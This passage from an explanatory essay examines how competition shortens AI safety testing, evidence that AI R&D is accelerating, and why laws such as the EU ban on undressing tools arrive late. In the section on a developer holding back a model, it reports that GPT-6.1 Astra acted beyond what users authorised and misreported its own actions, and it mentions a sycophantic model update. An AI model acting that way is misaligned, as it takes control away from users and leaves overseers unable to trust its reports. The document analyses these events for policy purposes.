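In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes got less than a week for newer models, according to the newspaper's report as relayed in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and adds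 that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was under growing competitive pressure. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, also mentions a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race.

The sources were anonymous, and GPT-4 may set an unusually high standard for comparison because six months is a long time for any software product. Automated tests can also cover more in a week than people could in 2023. Still, a week leaves hardly any time to fix the problems testers find, let alone test the model again.

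OpenAI released its sycophantic update less than two weeks after the newspaper's report. Its testers had raised their concern in time, so haste alone doesn't explain the failure. A longer test would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to investigate.

Competitors can affect a developer's safety rules as well as its release schedule. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that holds back alone may also lose customers to less careful competitors.

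Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing papers for a stock market listing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the company as in a tight race with OpenAI to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares has a strong financial reason to show that its best model is on the market, though the timing doesn't prove that the listing influenced the launch.

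Commercial pressure can also lead a developer to release a model with too many restrictions, as with Fable 5's broad biology filter. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it would refine the safeguards afterwards. Narrowing a broad filter after release is much safer than adding a missing one, because the delay mostly annoys users, such as students whose biology questions are blocked, instead of leaving a gap that could enable an attack.

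### Whether development is speeding up

Safeguards also fall behind if models improve faster than developers can study them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trend lines to past results and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to models that reason before they answer.

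The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time.

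The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may not represent messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

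The month before, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Both companies' findings can be true, since they concern different companies and measures. Google's position has become less clear, however. In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

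Faster progress does not necessarily leave more flaws unfixed. If models improve twice as fast on programming tests, they might bring twice as many new weaknesses, or hardly any more. AI can also speed up repairs, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Faster progress is a clearer problem for studies that take a fixed amount of time. If outside reviewers need three months to examine a model, and models improve twice as fast, the findings will be twice as far out of date when they appear.

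METR's work for Anthropic is an example. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1.

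### When a developer holds a model back

Developers do sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what a user had authorised and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

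OpenAI was under no less competitive pressure at the time. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a "breakneck" pace of releases, with GPT-6 Astra early in September and Sol and Luna a couple of weeks later. Both GPT-6.1 Astra and the updated GPT-4o behaved badly without anyone attacking them, but by 2026 OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question and let bad results stop a launch, which it had promised in 2025 to start doing.

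OpenAI had also slowed its development earlier in the summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face and to early signs that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened their training environments, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In November, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

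These measures count against the view that competition always wins out over caution. But the company itself is the source for them, and they mostly concern what models do by themselves, so they provide less evidence about jailbreaks and misuse. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, whereas a company behind its rivals would lose more by waiting. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories. A joint pause would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone, but competitors may find it difficult to agree on one. OpenAI's own delay lasted only about seven weeks, from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

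## Why laws and regulators arrive later still

X blocked many of Grok's sexualised edits two weeks after the surge began. The European Union's ban on AI undressing tools took effect eleven months after the surge, and Britain's regulator spent nine months investigating X without reaching a decision. A company can change its product on its own, but lawmakers have to agree on a rule, give companies notice and find somebody to enforce it. Scholars give several reasons why rules come late, and these reasons call for different remedies.

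### Explanations for late rules

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but its effects are then hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in it and people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Image models fit this description, since copies had spread widely before researchers counted them. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply later, which favours hosted models over downloadable ones.

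The pacing problem is that law moves more slowly than technology. Legislators may know exactly what is wrong and still need months or years to draft a rule, negotiate it and set up an authority. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues named the problem in the title of a 2011 book.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the evidence dilemma policymakers face when they must decide with incomplete evidence. Acting early may produce a useless or harmful rule, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Collingridge was concerned that a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads. The evidence dilemma would exist even if a technology stayed easy to change, because policymakers still would not know which change to make.

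Passing laws overnight would solve the pacing problem but would not help with the other two. AI-made intimate images are therefore a useful test case. Undressing apps had caused scandals for years, so ignorance of the harm cannot explain much of the delay.

### What the EU ban prohibits

In November 2025, before the surge on X, the European Commission published a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The part on AI was an omnibus, a law that amends several others at once. It was mainly meant to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Köver (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that members of the European Parliament pressed for a ban on undressing tools. They could attach the ban to the omnibus, which was already in progress.

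The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits offering or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigation and safety testing.

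A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the prohibited material, or if that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban therefore covers general chatbots and image generators as well as dedicated undressing sites. A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate will probably face criminal law instead.

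The law's preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard is realistic, given how often users get past filters, but "sufficiently" is vague. The Commission's guidelines are supposed to explain how the ban applies, but they were still a draft when the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and were open for comment until 8 January 2027.

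Much of what people did with Grok falls outside the ban. The preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures in which intimate parts do not show, so the ban does not cover a fake of a stranger in an ordinary bikini. It might cover the picture of the student in dental floss, because the list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks. Victims of the milder fakes still have whatever remedies national law gives them for violations of their privacy and image rights.

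The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing service with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, not €35 million, though that could still hurt a small business.

Open-weight models were harder to fit into the rules. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making their developers liable for every conceivable misuse, which it thought would stifle research and strengthen the largest companies. Under the new rules, anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but authorities first have to find the person who altered the model.

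### The first day of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that Indicator checked the ten most-visited undressing sites on the morning of 2 December and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide, so even perfect enforcement in the EU would affect only about a sixth of their traffic, unless it drove them out of business.

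The sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm they had consent. Indicator tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

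The test doesn't prove that any particular site broke the law, because the person in the picture did not exist and a site might in theory refuse photographs of real people who had not consented. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with photographs that volunteers have donated. The law's preamble asks for reliable proof of consent, which a checkbox that anyone can tick hardly provides in practice.

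A check on the ban's first morning cannot show whether enforcement will work, but it does show that the approaching deadline had persuaded few operators to leave. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that one site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. It also says that Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. Their involvement matters less than it would for a survey, because other people can easily check whether a website loads.

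Some countries were not ready either. Germany had given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office five months earlier. Austria had not named an authority, according to the Austrian Greens' press release *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026).

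The European Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok on X seems to fit both descriptions, while national authorities handle most undressing sites. The Commission also began to press the companies through which people find these tools. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta about how they keep undressing apps off their services.

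### From harm to rule to enforcement

The surge on X began on 31 December 2025. Counting from that day gives the following intervals.

| Event | Date | Time since the surge began |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X | 5 January 2026 | 5 days |
| Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 12 January 2026 | 12 days |
| X announces a block on revealing edits of real people | 14 January 2026 | 2 weeks |
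| The EU adopts its ban | 8 July 2026 | Just over 6 months |
| Ofcom begins deciding whether X met its duties | 14 October 2026 | 9½ months |
| The EU ban takes effect | 2 December 2026 | 11 months |
| Comments on the draft EU guidelines close | 8 January 2027 | Just over 12 months |

The wait for the ban was about 19 months if counted from the first press reports about Grok, in May 2025, and several years if counted from the first popular undressing apps.

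Six months is quick for an EU law, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. But another 147 days, about 44% of the eleven months, passed between the ban's adoption and the date it took effect. Lawmakers chose that interval to give companies time to adapt. Developers of a general image generator may need some months to build and test filters, but a site whose only product is undressing people has nothing to adapt, so a shorter deadline for such sites would probably not have harmed legitimate businesses.

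### Laws that already applied

Britain could act against X under an existing law, the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce it and deal with complaints. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, the duties on illegal content had been in force since 17 March 2025, more than nine months before the surge. Ofcom's codes of practice already described suitable measures, such as simple reporting tools and properly staffed moderation teams.

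Many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the Act. dig.watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that coverage depends on whether the service lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom could investigate how X handled the images because people shared them on a social network, but it had much less scope to examine how a standalone chatbot created them. Ofcom set out these limits on 3 February 2026 in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act*.

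By 14 October, Ofcom's investigation had reached the stage of deciding whether X met its legal duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found that some users could still reach pornography on X without an age check. The investigation led X to improve its systems before any ruling, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, reporting and complaints. Ofcom still has to put provisional findings to X and consider its reply before it can impose a penalty. These steps protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but they take time even when the law is clear.

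The EU also had a law in place, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create, and to do so before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Vergnolle (2026), a legal scholar, found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

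X might dispute that reading, and the Commission had still not resolved its DSA investigation of Grok, which it opened in January 2026, when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. But regulators could have noticed before the scandal that the reports left out a chatbot that millions of people could see on the platform. They could have requested the missing assessment in the summer of 2025, after the first press reports, without any new legislation. This part of the delay looks like a failure of enforcement, though Vergnolle also describes intense US government pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less.

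Existing law was not sufficient everywhere. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. Eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, but many of the others had only a page or search result linking their names to such material.

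Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for applying only after the harm has occurred and for relying on victims to find and report the images. The strictest duties also apply only to the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often outside Europe. The undressing ban addresses the first complaint by targeting the tools, but it sets no deadline for removing images. American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours, though these were also delayed. The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 but gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, so that duty was not yet in force during the surge. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) was still warning companies in September that they had "only weeks left" to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

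### Rules written for particular uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. A system for ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan counts as high-risk and must meet strict requirements, while one for recommending films mostly does not.

This works for a product with a fixed purpose. A general-purpose model can both rank job applicants and recommend films, and its developer may have intended neither use. Lawmakers therefore added a separate set of duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They also gave a provider's responsibilities to any company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The original developer must give that company documents, information about known failures and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified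 that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore end this duty, even if customers keep using the system that way.

The undressing ban avoids some of this difficulty because it covers what a system foreseeably does, as well as what its maker intended. A chatbot company therefore cannot avoid the ban by describing its product as a writing assistant. But what counts as foreseeable depends on testing, and nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might produce. That hardly matters for undressing after 2025, because any competent developer knows that some users will try it. It would matter much more for a harm that nobody has seen yet.

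### The duties that the EU postponed

The law that introduced the ban also delayed most requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
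| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Some systems will have even longer to comply. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a hiring tool that a private company puts on the market in November 2027 has no such final date. Generative products change often, so the exemption may be short for many of them, but it gives companies a reason to release a system just before the new date.

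The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities. Companies would have had to prove compliance without agreed methods. The pacing problem does not describe this delay very well, because the legislation was finished in 2024, before the standards and offices needed to apply it.

The omnibus also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can detect.

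### The United States: quick orders and slow bills

A June 2026 executive order asked AI companies to give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order called this a "voluntary framework" and stated that it created no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that it works as licensing anyway. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

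The argument is persuasive about incentives, because a company that has watched a competitor's best models disappear from the market will think hard before refusing a voluntary request. But two interventions are weak evidence of a settled system, and outsiders cannot easily examine it. The Information found in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the government was withholding the details.

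These interventions were also much faster than anything in Europe. Officials acted against Anthropic three days after a release, partly because they did not first have to publish criteria, consult anyone or hear an appeal. A formal licensing law would be slower, but companies would know in advance what they had to prove.

Congress has passed no such law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

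| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

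Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. OpenAI took about ten weeks to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so at that pace it could release seven or eight more versions before the measures applied. By most estimates, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so people could probably download the equivalent of today's leading models by then. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators, but companies could start reporting serious incidents much sooner than they could host permanent inspectors.

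In the meantime, older American law lets the Federal Trade Commission investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reports that the agency began such an investigation in the summer and demanded documents on incidents and safeguards. Consumer law is well suited to cases where a company misleads customers about its product's safety, but less suited to cases where an honest company's product helps a criminal attack someone else.

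### When early rules rest on thin evidence

Some people defend slow lawmaking, and the AI Act partly supports their case. Lawmakers wrote the first version before they knew how people would use general-purpose models, then had to add rules for those models and later postpone many of the other rules. The omnibus acknowledges that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. The order against Anthropic supports the case for slowness more strongly, because officials issued it before anyone had published a comparison with other models.

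A premature rule can also do harm that is hard to undo. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors can, and they may defend a rule once they have built their business around it. A law that requires a particular safeguard might keep developers using it after attackers have learned to defeat it. Collingridge's dilemma applies to regulation too, because a rule is easiest to change before anyone depends on it.

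These objections are weak against a ban on undressing tools, because the victims, the method and the damage were well known, and hardly anyone needs software that undresses identifiable people without their consent. The objections are much stronger against legal limits on how quickly capabilities may grow. Researchers disagree about how to measure capabilities and how much danger a given increase adds, so a limit could easily be too strict, too loose or aimed at the wrong thing.

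Rules that mainly produce information, such as duties to report incidents or give evaluators access, fall between these cases. They impose relatively little burden if a danger turns out to be small, and they help lawmakers decide what to require next. Evaluators need access to open-weight models before publication because their release is irreversible.
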